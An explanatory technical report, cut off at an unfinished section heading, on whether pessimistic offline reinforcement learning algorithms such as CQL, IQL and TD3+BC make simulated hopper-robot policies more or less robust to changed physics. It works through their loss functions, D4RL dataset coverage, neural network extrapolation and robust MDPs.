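# Does pessimism make offline reinforcement learning policies more or less robust to changed physics?

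## What is a pessimistic offline policy, and what counts as changed physics?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns to choose a series of actions from a numerical reward. Usually it learns online, by trial and error. The controller acts in the world or in a simulator, and the algorithm adjusts it based on the outcome. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm must produce a controller from a fixed dataset of recorded behavior alone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that reusing existing data is attractive because trial and error is expensive on robots and dangerous in traffic or medicine.

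The main offline algorithms are pessimistic, or conservative, meaning that some training rule keeps the controller from relying on actions the dataset does not support. Pessimism is a remedy for a particular fault in learning from logs. It is a separate question whether it also makes the controller more or less robust when the physics differs from that in the log, and either answer is intuitively plausible.

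### A one-legged robot

The hopper, one of the field's standard test beds, is a simulated robot with a torso, a single leg and three motorized joints. Its task is to hop forward as fast as possible without falling. Its *state* at any moment consists of eleven numbers, which give its height, angles and velocities. An *action* consists of three numbers, one torque command per joint. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robust learning methods, runs the hopper with one action every 8 milliseconds and at most 1,000 actions per episode, so a full episode lasts eight seconds.

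The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, written $T(s'|s,a)$; in plain speech, the physics. A *policy* is the controller itself, here a neural network that takes in a state and puts out an action. After each action the hopper earns a reward, which Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, write as

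$$r = v - 0.001\,\|a\|^2 + 1,$$

where $v$ is the forward speed, the middle term is a small charge for effort, and the 1 is a bonus for still being upright. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over an episode, which ends after 1,000 steps or at a fall. Hopping at 2.5 metres per second for the full eight seconds earns about 3,500. Hopping at the same speed and falling after two seconds earns about 875. Most of what a policy can lose, it loses by falling.

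The value function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Training usually gives later rewards slightly less weight, multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$, such as 0.99, for each step. Given an accurate $Q$, an agent can choose the best action in any state by picking the one with the highest $Q$.

Suppose an engineer trains a hopper policy from logs and then runs it on a hopper whose foot joint has stiffened, or whose motors deliver only 80% of their old torque. None of the eleven numbers gives joint stiffness or motor strength, so the policy still outputs the action that suited the old body. The change can be seen only in where the hopper ends up next.

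### Three kinds of learner

Behavior cloning is the simplest way to get a policy from a log. It ignores the rewards and trains a network to predict the action that the *behavior policy* took in each recorded state. The behavior policy is the controller, or mixture of controllers, that produced the dataset. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that the training error is measured only on states the expert visited, but small mistakes lead the cloned policy into other states, where its error may be large.

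Online learners collect their own experience. The relevant ones here are PPO (proximal policy optimization), which learns from experience newly collected by the current policy, and SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), which also store and reuse older experience. With all three, early versions of the policy make many mistakes, and the algorithm learns from them.

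Pessimistic offline learners use rewards, as the online ones do, but have only the log. The reason for their pessimism becomes clear if one runs an ordinary online algorithm on a log and watches what happens to $Q$. A typical update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The maximum covers every action the hopper could take in the next state, including actions that never occur there in the log. The network can only guess the values of those actions. Suppose the logged action is worth 200, five untried actions are each truly worth 150, and the network's guesses for those five are 60, 110, 150, 190 and 240. The guesses average 150, which is correct, but the maximum is 240. This overestimate enters the target for the preceding state, then the target for the state before that, and the policy drifts towards an action worse than the logged one.

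In online training, this error corrects itself because the hopper tries the overrated action, earns less reward than predicted, and $Q$ comes down. The hopper can't try the action in offline training, so it never gets that evidence. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, cite earlier work in which strong online algorithms, run on an expert's recorded trajectories, produced $Q$ values that diverged.

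Hence the pessimism. Some methods, such as BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) and TD3+BC (TD3 plus a cloning term), hold the policy's actions near the logged ones. CQL (conservative Q-learning) pushes down the value of actions outside the log, and IQL (implicit Q-learning) avoids evaluating such actions at all. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, use a narrower definition, in which a value function $\hat{Q}$ is pessimistic if it is a lower bound on the true one:

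$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \le Q(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in the dataset and every action } a.$$

That condition covers all actions, but only in states that the dataset contains. Pessimism addresses *out-of-distribution actions*, which are actions that the dataset does not support in a state it does contain. A stiff joint or a weak motor tends to produce *out-of-distribution states*, which the dataset contains rarely or not at all, and the condition does not cover those.

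### What the logs contain

How quickly the hopper reaches an unfamiliar state depends on *coverage*, meaning how much of the space of states and actions the dataset contains. Many of the experiments on this question use the datasets that Fu and colleagues released in 2020 under the name D4RL, or descendants of them. For the hopper they come in levels:

- *Expert* data comes from a policy that SAC trained to completion.
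- *Medium* data comes from a SAC policy whose training stopped early. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) puts it at about a third of the expert's performance.
- *Medium-expert* data is a half-and-half mixture of the two.
- *Medium-replay* data is everything the algorithm had stored on the way to the medium policy, including its earliest attempts.

The levels differ in quality, as their names suggest, and also in the kind of experience they contain. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) lists the sizes and average returns of the hopper datasets, and the last column here is calculated from these by division.

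| Hopper dataset | Transitions | Episodes | Average return | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 999,494 | 1,027 | 3,511 | 973 |
| Medium | 999,906 | 2,186 | 1,422 | 457 |
| Medium-replay | 402,000 | 2,041 | 467 | 197 |

An episode stops short of 1,000 steps only when the hopper falls. At an average of 457 steps, more than half of the medium episodes must have ended in a fall, and at 197 steps at least four fifths of the medium-replay ones. The expert log is nearly all smooth hopping. It has the best behavior and probably the least information about what to do when the hopper tips forward. (A recorded fall is not a recorded rescue, of course, so even the medium log may contain few examples of getting out of trouble.)

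This also complicates any comparison between offline and online learners. An online learner lacks the pessimism, but it has also trained on different and usually more varied experience, so a difference in robustness could come from the pessimism or from the training data.

### Which changes count

In the simplest case of changed physics, two decision problems have the same states, actions and rewards and differ only in their transition probabilities. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for transfer between environments with mismatched dynamics, defines this case formally. The *nominal environment* is the one whose dynamics produced the logged data. ODRL also gives the learner a little data from the changed environment, whereas in this report the policy gets none and is used without adaptation.

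The obvious examples of changed physics are changes to the body or the ground. Lyu and colleagues multiply the hopper's friction or gravity by factors from 0.1 to 5, restrict how far a joint can turn, or resize a limb. Chen and colleagues use a narrower range, scaling gravity, body shape and motor strength by factors between 0.6 and 1.4. Saying that a policy is "robust to changed gravity" therefore means little without stating the factor.

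Motor strength needs more care, because it enters the literature under two names. Ayabe and colleagues simulate motor faults by altering the policy's commands. At the start of an episode they fix one number $\delta_i$ per joint, between −0.3 and 0.3 for the hopper, and until the episode ends each command $a_i$ reaches the robot as $(1+\delta_i)\,a_i$. They call this an action perturbation, which sounds like something other than physics. But write $k_i = 1+\delta_i$, let $k \odot a$ stand for the commands after scaling, and define

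$$T_k(s'|s,a) = T(s'|s,\,k \odot a).$$

$T_k$ counts as dynamics because it gives the next state from the current state and the policy's command, and it differs from $T$. A policy that outputs $a$ faces the same situation whether the world scales its commands or has dynamics $T_k$. For a motor whose torque is proportional to its command, multiplying the command by 0.8 is the same fault as multiplying the motor's gear by 0.8, and the fault's label depends on where the programmer inserted the multiplication.

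Scaling the commands is equivalent to scaling the motors' gear, except for two small differences. First, the simulator clips commands to the range −1 to 1, so a factor above 1 on the command cannot push a motor past its old limit, while a stronger gear can. Second, the reward's effort penalty is computed from the scaled command, so scaling the command also changes the penalty. With three commands of size at most 1, that penalty never exceeds 0.003 per step, compared with a bonus of 1 for staying upright.

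All of these are *lasting changes*: the altered dynamics hold for the whole episode. A *passing push* is a brief disturbance after which the nominal dynamics return. Chen and colleagues apply a force of 60 newtons to the hopper's torso for 12 steps, about a tenth of a second, and repeat it every 250 steps. Under a lasting change, every action has a slightly different effect than under the nominal dynamics, and errors can build up throughout the episode. After a push, actions have their usual effects again, but the policy needs sensible actions for the unusual posture the hopper has been left in.

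If commands arrive one step late, the next state depends on the current state and the previous command, which is not among the eleven numbers in the state. Strictly speaking, there is then no rule $T(s'|s,a)$ over the original states. Adding the previous command to the state restores one, so delay counts as changed dynamics, but in a larger state space than the one the policy observes.

Tests with sensor noise or corrupted training data are also often called robustness tests, but they differ from tests of changed physics. Sensor noise distorts the policy's observations, while the body behaves as it did in the logged data. Corrupted training data, such as wrong rewards or altered actions, interferes with learning, and the policy is then usually evaluated in the nominal environment. Ayabe and colleagues separate training-time from testing-time robustness for this reason. An algorithm called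 "robust" may target any of these problems, and success at filtering out bad records is not evidence that a policy can hop with weak motors.

### Return and retention

Two measures of how well a policy withstands a change are its return in the changed environment and its *retention*, which is that return divided by the policy's return in the nominal environment. These measures can lead to different conclusions.

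Retention and absolute return can rank the same two policies differently. Suppose policy A earns 3,000 on the healthy hopper and 1,800 on one with weak motors, while policy B earns 1,500 and 1,350. A retains 60% of its return and B retains 90%, so B is more robust by retention, but A still earns 450 more with weak motors. The same reversal occurred in Ayabe and colleagues' tests with random motor faults, where TD3+BC fell from 3,597 to 2,027 when trained on expert data (56% retention) and from 1,969 to 1,569 when trained on medium data (80%).

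Return is the better measure for choosing a policy to deploy on a damaged robot. Retention is closer to the question of what pessimism does, because it sets aside how good the policy was to begin with, but it can overrate cautious policies. A hopper that stood still for eight seconds would collect about 1,000 from the upright bonus and probably the same with weaker motors, giving it a retention near 100%. Retention is also not meaningful for robots whose return can drop below zero.

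Many papers instead report a *normalized score*, which assigns 0 to the return of a random policy and 100 to an expert's. The ratio of two normalized scores differs slightly from the retention because normalization subtracts the random policy's return from each return. For the hopper, the random policy's return is about −20, so the difference is negligible.

### Why the answer is not obvious

One expectation is that pessimism makes a policy more robust, because keeping to actions whose consequences are recorded in the log leaves a margin for error. A learner without that restraint may settle on a faster gait that works only when the motors have exactly their nominal strength. With a tenth less torque, a robot using that gait would fall over, while one using an ordinary gait would only slow down.

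The opposite expectation is that a pessimistic policy will act poorly as soon as changed physics pushes it into situations the log doesn't cover. Ayabe and colleagues suspect that the conservative strategy "may backfire" at test time. Weltevrede and colleagues note that earlier work has linked too much conservatism to poor generalization, though they dispute that the amount is what matters. The weak motor shows how pessimism could hurt. With the motor at 80% strength, the hopper needs a command 25% larger to produce the same torque. If the log has no commands that large for the hopper's posture, pessimism discourages the correction it needs.

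That argument is weaker than it seems, because an online learner trained on healthy motors had no reason to learn the larger command either. Its advantage more likely comes from the states it visited. It may have passed through the slow, low, tilted postures that weak motors lead to, and learned something about them. So the two expectations differ on how far the change carries the hopper from the states in the log. If the first is right, pessimistic policies should hold up best under small lasting changes, where the hopper stays among recorded states. If the second is right, they should do worst after a hard push, and worse still when the log came from an expert that rarely stumbled.

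## What do CQL, IQL and TD3+BC actually constrain?

How a pessimistic policy behaves after the physics changes depends on what its training did and did not constrain. CQL, IQL and TD3+BC constrain a policy in quite different ways, as their loss functions show. Below, $D$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}$ is an average over the states in it.

### CQL: lower the values of untried actions

Ordinary Q-learning shrinks the Bellman error, the gap between $Q(s,a)$ and its target, written $y$ here. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to it. The standard version of CQL minimizes

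$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta(\cdot|s)}Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

Here $\hat\pi_\beta(\cdot|s)$ gives the frequency of each action in the log at state $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum runs over all actions, tried or not. (For continuous torques it becomes an integral, which implementations estimate from sampled actions.)

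The log-sum-exp term is a smooth approximation of the maximum. In the earlier example, the logged action is worth 200 and five untried actions have guessed values of 60, 110, 150, 190 and 240. The log-sum-exp of all six is almost exactly 240, so the penalty is 240 − 200 = 40. Minimizing it pushes each action's value down in proportion to $\exp Q(s,a)$ and pushes the logged action's value up. Nearly all the downward push falls on the action overrated at 240. Once that action has dropped to 190, ten points below the logged one, its share of the push is less than one part in 20,000. CQL therefore mostly corrects values close to or above the logged action's, with little effect on those clearly below it.

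There is also a close link to behavior cloning. For a single logged action $a$, the penalty equals

$$-\log\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')},$$

which is the usual cloning loss for a policy that picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp Q$. With a very large $\alpha$, the Bellman error hardly matters and $Q$ just encodes what the behavior policy did.

Kumar and colleagues prove two lower bounds, both only for states in the dataset. If the penalty only lowers values, a large enough $\alpha$ puts $Q(s,a)$ below its true value for every action in those states, which is the strict definition of pessimism that Weltevrede and colleagues use. If the penalty also raises the values of logged actions, as in the formula above, the bound is weaker and covers only the policy's *average* value in a state, so the values of individual logged actions may be too high.

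### IQL: never evaluate an untried action

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the overrated guesses by never using them. IQL first fits a state value $V(s)$, a single number for how good a state is, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\,\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}(Q(s,a)<V(s))\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so logged actions better than $V(s)$ get weight $\tau$ and worse ones get weight $1-\tau$. The minimizer is called an expectile. Suppose the log has two equally frequent actions in a state, with values 100 and 200. With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is their mean, 150. With $\tau=0.9$, solving $0.9\,(200-V)=0.1\,(V-100)$ gives $V=190$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches 200, the value of the best logged action. The sample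 code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses $\tau=0.7$, which would give $V=170$ in this example.

The Q-function then learns from $V$ by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

This has no maximum over actions, and no untried action enters it anywhere. Kostrikov and colleagues keep $V$ and $Q$ separate so that the expectile covers only the choice of action, while $Q$ averages over the next states an action may lead to. With one combined function, a mediocre action that once had a lucky outcome would look good. IQL is thus optimistic about which logged action to choose and neutral about where that action leads. (A robust MDP, which judges a policy by its worst return over a set of possible dynamics, would put a minimum where IQL has this average.)

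Finally, IQL trains the policy $\pi$ by weighted imitation, maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\exp\!\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\,\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

The difference $Q-V$ is the *advantage*, or how much an action's value exceeds the state's value. In the example, the two actions' advantages differ by 100, so the better action gets $e^{1}\approx 2.7$ times the other's weight with $\beta=0.01$ and $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$ times with $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0$ the weights are equal, so IQL learns its policy by behavior cloning.

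This last step only reweights logged actions, so the policy it fits stays among them. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that such actions lie in the convex hull of the dataset's actions, meaning they are weighted averages of logged actions. If the hopper's largest logged command in some posture is 0.5, IQL cannot learn 0.6 there.

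### TD3+BC: stay near the logged action

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave TD3's value learning as it is and add one term to the policy's objective. The policy outputs a single action $\pi(s)$ and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\frac1N\sum_i|Q(s_i,a_i)|}.$$

The denominator, the mean absolute value of $Q$ over the $N$ logged transitions, keeps the balance between the two terms independent of the size of the rewards. The default is $\alpha=2.5$. Raising $\alpha$ makes TD3+BC less conservative, the opposite of the effect of raising CQL's $\alpha$.

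Consider one state with one logged action, 0.2, and suppose that $Q$ rises with the action at a constant slope $g$. The policy then maximizes $\lambda g a-(a-0.2)^2$. Setting the derivative $\lambda g-2(a-0.2)$ to zero gives

$$a=0.2+\frac{\lambda g}{2}.$$

With a mean absolute $Q$ of 250, the default $\alpha$ gives $\lambda=0.01$, and a slope of $g=40$ moves the action from 0.2 to 0.4. With the same slope, the action would be 0.28 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.52 at $\alpha=4$. At the default $\alpha$, a slope of 200 gives 1.2, which exceeds the hopper's limit of 1. TD3+BC penalizes distance from the logged action but doesn't forbid it, so a steep enough error in $Q$ can still move the policy far from that action.

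As $\alpha$ goes to zero, so does $\lambda$. Only the squared distance remains, so TD3+BC becomes behavior cloning and its policy outputs the logged action, 0.2. If the log has several actions for the same state, 0.2 stands for their mean. For example, −0.6 and 1.0 average to 0.2, though nobody may ever have tried 0.2 in that state. Fujimoto and Gu varied $\alpha$ and found that performance on some tasks began to drop towards 1, where TD3+BC is closer to imitation, and towards 4, where it is closer to unrestrained reinforcement learning.

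| Algorithm | Restraint acts on | Role of untried actions in value learning | Setting that gives cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | the value function | training lowers their values | very large $\alpha$ |
| IQL | the value function and the policy | none | $\beta=0$ |
| TD3+BC | the policy | the policy's own choices enter the targets | $\alpha$ near 0 |

The second column follows *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents* (Fu, Wu and Boulet, 2022), which also tested whether the restraints work. They trained several dynamics models on the log and took disagreement between the models about an action's outcome as a sign that the action was unfamiliar. Policies from all three algorithms mostly took actions with low disagreement, while policies from COMBO, which also trains on outcomes generated by a learned model, sometimes took riskier ones. So in the nominal environment, the three restraints work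 roughly as intended.

### Every average runs over logged states

All of these formulas take expectations over the logged dataset $D$. CQL's penalty covers every possible action, but only in logged states. IQL and TD3+BC compare the policy with the logged action, and unvisited states have no logged action. The next state $s'$ in the value targets also comes from the log.

Suppose two hopper policies choose identical actions in every state of the dataset. When the torso tips 30 degrees further forward than it ever does in the dataset, one policy swings the leg forward to catch the fall and the other commands full torque in the wrong direction. Both policies get the same score under each of the three objectives. Changing $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\tau$ would not separate them, because these parameters only rescale terms that are already equal.

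*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways a policy can end up in an OOD state at test time: it takes an unsupported action, the environment is random, or something like wind or a human disturbs the robot. Pessimism addresses the first but not outside disturbances such as wind.

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as supported if its frequency in the dataset at a given state exceeds a small threshold. Under this definition, an unseen state has no supported actions, so a rule like "take only supported actions" would exclude every action there, whether helpful or harmful.

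Kumar and colleagues were open about this in 2020. They note that learning $Q$ offline involves no shift in states, since the updates never query $Q$ in unfamiliar ones, but that the policy may still meet such states at test time. Several later experiments suggest that it does, and that it matters even when the physics stays the same:

- Fujimoto and Gu ran each finished policy for ten episodes and compared the worst episode with the average. Online TD3 policies were consistent, while every offline algorithm they tried had some episodes far below its average. Random action choices can't explain this, because TD3+BC's policy is deterministic. Their tentative explanation is poor generalization to unobserved states.
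- Mao and colleagues collected 50,000 states from each policy trained on the medium-expert data of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Policies from CQL and TD3+BC tended to wander into states outside the dataset, and an online-trained value function rated some of those states extremely low.
- Park and colleagues measured how far a policy's actions were from an expert's, in dataset states and in the states that the policy itself reached. They then let IQL policies keep training online on six tasks. In many of the tasks, the error in dataset states stayed flat while the error in the policy's own states fell, and the latter was the better predictor of return.

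The result from Park and colleagues is the most informative of these because it separates errors in familiar states from errors in unfamiliar ones. Offline training had already reduced errors in familiar states about as far as it could. Their tasks were mazes, a kitchen and a robotic hand, so the finding may not fully apply to a hopper.

Pessimism can still affect what a policy does in unfamiliar states, because training changes weights that the network uses in every state. Two algorithms that learn different torques for a slightly tilted hopper will probably also give different torques for a badly tilted one. That difference is a side effect of training, and nothing in the objectives pushes it towards caution.

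### How a network extrapolates

The policy has no training target in an unfamiliar state, so its action there depends on how its network extrapolates. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, computes a function made of linear pieces joined at bends. Training has no data with which to place more bends outside the dataset, so the last piece continues. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that very wide networks of this kind approach a linear function along any direction from the origin.

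*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, fitting small networks to $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3 and then querying them outside that range. Beyond $x=3$, a ReLU network keeps about the slope it had at the edge, roughly following $6x-9$, so at $x=6$ it gives about 27 instead of the true 36. A network of sigmoid units flattens because the units' outputs level off, but it does so at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, which matches neither the value at the edge of the data (9) nor the average over the data (3).

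Suppose a hopper policy has learned to raise a joint's torque by 2 units per radian of forward tilt, from 0.1 at zero tilt, and the log contains tilts of up to 0.1 radians. At 0.5 radians, extending that line gives a torque of 1.1, which the simulator clips to the maximum of 1. Full torque is a decent guess if the right response is to push back harder as the tilt grows, but it is unjustified if the slope was an accident of the last few logged states.

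TD3+BC's network also has to extrapolate further when the log covers a narrower range of states, because TD3+BC subtracts each state variable's dataset mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the tilt in a smooth expert log has a standard deviation of 0.05 radians, a tilt 0.3 radians above the mean enters the network as 6. In a messier log with a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, the same deviation enters as 1.5.

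Networks with many inputs often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets with shifts such as blurring, noise and unfamiliar drawing styles. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs moved toward a constant near the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a network trained with squared error, that prediction is the average of the training targets. The researchers' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs match the network's weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed bias terms dominate the output.

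A policy that behaved this way would drift towards the average action in the log. However, Kang and colleagues did not test controllers, and left imitation learning and Q-learning to later work. They also found exceptions, including a network that estimated age from photographs. Its estimates rose away from the average as they added speckled noise, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can activate a learned feature strongly as well as weakly. For example, a fall faster than any in the log might strongly activate a feature that responds to speed.

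Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two accounts by applying them to different networks. Regression networks with few inputs and no normalization tend to extrapolate linearly, while the outputs of networks with many inputs tend to approach a constant. A standard hopper policy, with eleven inputs, is probably closer to the first case, and a robot steering by camera closer to the second.

Network design can also change how a policy behaves far from its data. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied layer normalization, which rescales a layer's signals to a standard size. They proved that in infinitely wide networks, one such layer keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the data, and that without it some datasets lead to unbounded outputs. Consistent with this, ordinary networks with two layers of 128 units,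 tested on three toy curves, continued the trend at the edge of the data without normalization but soon levelled off with it. Layer normalization is separate from pessimism, so two implementations of the same offline algorithm could act very differently after a hard push if only one has the extra layer.

### When the average action is safe

Drifting to an average action is sometimes cautious. If a robot arm takes velocity commands and its log contains as many movements to the left as to the right, the average command is close to zero and the arm slows to a stop, which is harmless for most arms. It is also harmless for a wheeled robot on flat ground to drift to an average command that is a slow crawl.

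Outputting the average action is a bad idea for the hopper. Hopping alternates between pushing off and pulling the leg in, and the average of those torques suits neither phase. A hopper that holds it while tipping forward will fall. A car on a bend has the same problem, since the average steering angle over a long drive is roughly straight ahead. The average is safe in tasks where one fixed action does little harm in any state, but balancing robots have no such action. Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible constant output can be more dangerous than a runaway one, because it arouses less suspicion.

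Values can drift too. Suppose the hopper is about to fall and the true value is 20, but $Q$ moves towards its average over the log, say 250. That is a large overestimate, even though training made $Q$ pessimistic wherever it could. It usually does no harm at test time, because only the policy network chooses actions. But Fujimoto and Gu report that the CQL code samples several actions from the policy during evaluation and takes the one with the highest Q-value, so Q-values in unfamiliar states directly affect what the robot does.

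### Pessimism at the moment of acting

All the pessimism described so far happens before deployment. IQL, for instance, trains two Q-functions and uses the smaller of their estimates, but the finished policy uses neither function. It maps states to actions in the same way whether or not they resemble the states in the logged data.

An agent could instead be cautious while it acts. One way is to keep several value estimates $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$, each based on a different guess about the physics, and choose

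$$a(s)=\arg\max_a\,\min_i\,Q_i(s,a).$$

Suppose a hard push-off is worth 300 with healthy motors and 20 with weak ones, while a gentle one is worth 200 and 150. The worst cases are 20 and 150, so an agent that maximizes the worst case pushes gently. It makes this comparison in whatever state it is in, even one that no log contains. CQL training on data from healthy motors doesn't include this comparison, because the data has no examples of weak motors.

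Kang and colleagues provide a working example of caution when choosing an action, though in image classification. Their agent earns 1 for naming the right class, loses 4 for naming a wrong one, and gets 0 for abstaining. One version predicts the reward of each option and picks the highest. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any given class is $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$, so as images become less familiar and the predictions drift towards their averages, abstaining comes to have the highest predicted reward. This version abstained more and more as the images got noisier. A standard classifier, which had learned only to name the most likely class, almost never abstained and earned much less on the unfamiliar images. Both networks' outputs presumably drifted in a similar way, but only the reward predictor's drifted towards a safe option.

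Acting on values at test time is not cautious in itself. Park and colleagues improved IQL on many tasks by nudging each action at test time in the direction that increases $Q$. This relies on $Q$ being right about the current state, but under changed physics $Q$ still describes the old robot. Ni and colleagues argue more broadly that offline training should prepare a policy to keep adapting, with a memory of what its recent actions did. Such a policy could detect that its commands are producing less motion than they used to, which it couldn't tell from a single observation of the hopper's eleven state values. Theirs is a position paper, so it argues for a research program more than it shows that the approach works.

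A policy that is cautious at decision time must also detect unfamiliar inputs, and its detector has to extrapolate too. If all $n$ value estimates are wrong in the same way, their minimum is no safer than any one of them. Rocha and colleagues tested groups of networks on distant inputs to a wave-like function and found that the networks could be confidently wrong together. Measures based on distance from the data made the opposite error, giving the highest uncertainty to queries whose answers the training data determined.

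Asking a human for help avoids part of this if there is time to ask and the robot can wait safely. A delivery robot on a pavement can stop and call an operator, but the hopper is already falling and has to send its next command within 8 milliseconds.

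## Is pessimism about values the same as robustness to different dynamics?

Pessimistic and robust learners can use nearly the same formula, but they lower the values of actions for different reasons. A pessimistic learner does so when it has little data on an action, and a robust learner does so when the action would turn out badly under different physics. Pessimism therefore brings robustness only to uncertainty from limited data, which has little to do with physical changes such as stiff joints or weak motors.

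### Two ways to lower a value

A robust MDP replaces the single rule $T$ with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, which holds several possible distributions over the next state for each state and action. The robust Bellman update is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s')=\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

A robust update uses the worst next-state distribution in a set, as if an opponent picked the physics after seeing the agent's action. A common choice of set contains every distribution within total-variation distance $\rho$ of the nominal one. This distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, so the worst case moves a share $\rho$ from the best next states to the worst one. Suppose an action always leaves the hopper in an upright posture with value 250, and a fallen hopper has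 value 0. With $\rho=0.1$, the worst case is a 10% chance of falling, so the update uses $0.9 \times 250 = 225$ instead of 250.

A pessimistic update keeps one estimate of the dynamics, $\hat P$, taken from the log, and subtracts a penalty that depends on how often the log contains the action:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\big[V(s')\big]-\frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}.$$

The square root is there because the error of an average over $n$ samples shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) introduces pessimism with a choice between slot-machine arms, where the pessimist picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimate. CQL, IQL and TD3+BC don't count samples, but they similarly favor actions that are well represented in the data.

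### Same formula, different set

The two updates coincide when the uncertainty set contains the dynamics that are still consistent with the logged data. *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses such a set in an offline algorithm, centering it on the logged frequencies and choosing the radius from the amount of data so that the true nominal dynamics lie inside with high probability. If the radius is $\rho_n=k/\sqrt n$, taking the minimum over the total-variation set lowers the value by at most $\gamma k\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})/\sqrt n$, which has the same form as the pessimistic penalty.

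With $k=1$, the upright posture worth 250 is valued at 225 after 100 samples, 247.5 after 10,000 and 249.75 after a million. Shrinking the penalty this way is sensible if the worry is that the log is misleading, since a million samples are enough to show how the healthy hopper behaves, though not how a hopper with a stiff joint would. If the stiff joint makes the hopper fall 10% of the time, the posture it aims for is worth 225 in expectation however long the log is. To guard against that, an engineer has to set the radius to 0.1 and leave it there as the data grow.

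Some offline methods called "robust" use a set of possible dynamics that shrinks as data become more plentiful. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains several dynamics models on the logged data and updates each value using whichever model gives the lowest target. The models' predictions differ where data are scarce, which makes the lowest target low. With plentiful data the predictions are similar, and the update is nearly the nominal one. But all the models are trained on data from the same healthy robot, so none of them represents a robot with a stiff joint.

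The set is even narrower for other pessimistic algorithms. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) writes several of them, including BCQ and IQL, as robust MDPs. The set contains only the logged transition frequencies for each state-action pair in the log, and only a jump to an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, for any other pair. These algorithms are therefore equivalent to solving robust MDPs, but the set contains no alternative physics for logged actions, and a stiff joint changes the outcomes of those actions.

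Theorists who want both protections put in both terms. Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces*, learn a simulator's dynamics from queries. Their estimation error falls as the queries accumulate, while the radius $\rho$ that covers the gap between simulator and reality is a separate choice. Wang, Shi and Chi (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*, start from a fixed dataset, as does *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022). Both compute a pessimistic estimate of a robust value, which in outline is

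$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P:\,D(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V(s')\big]-\frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}.$$

With enough data the last term vanishes and the minimum stays. If pessimism already implied robustness to changed physics, the minimum would be redundant.

### How much any policy can lose

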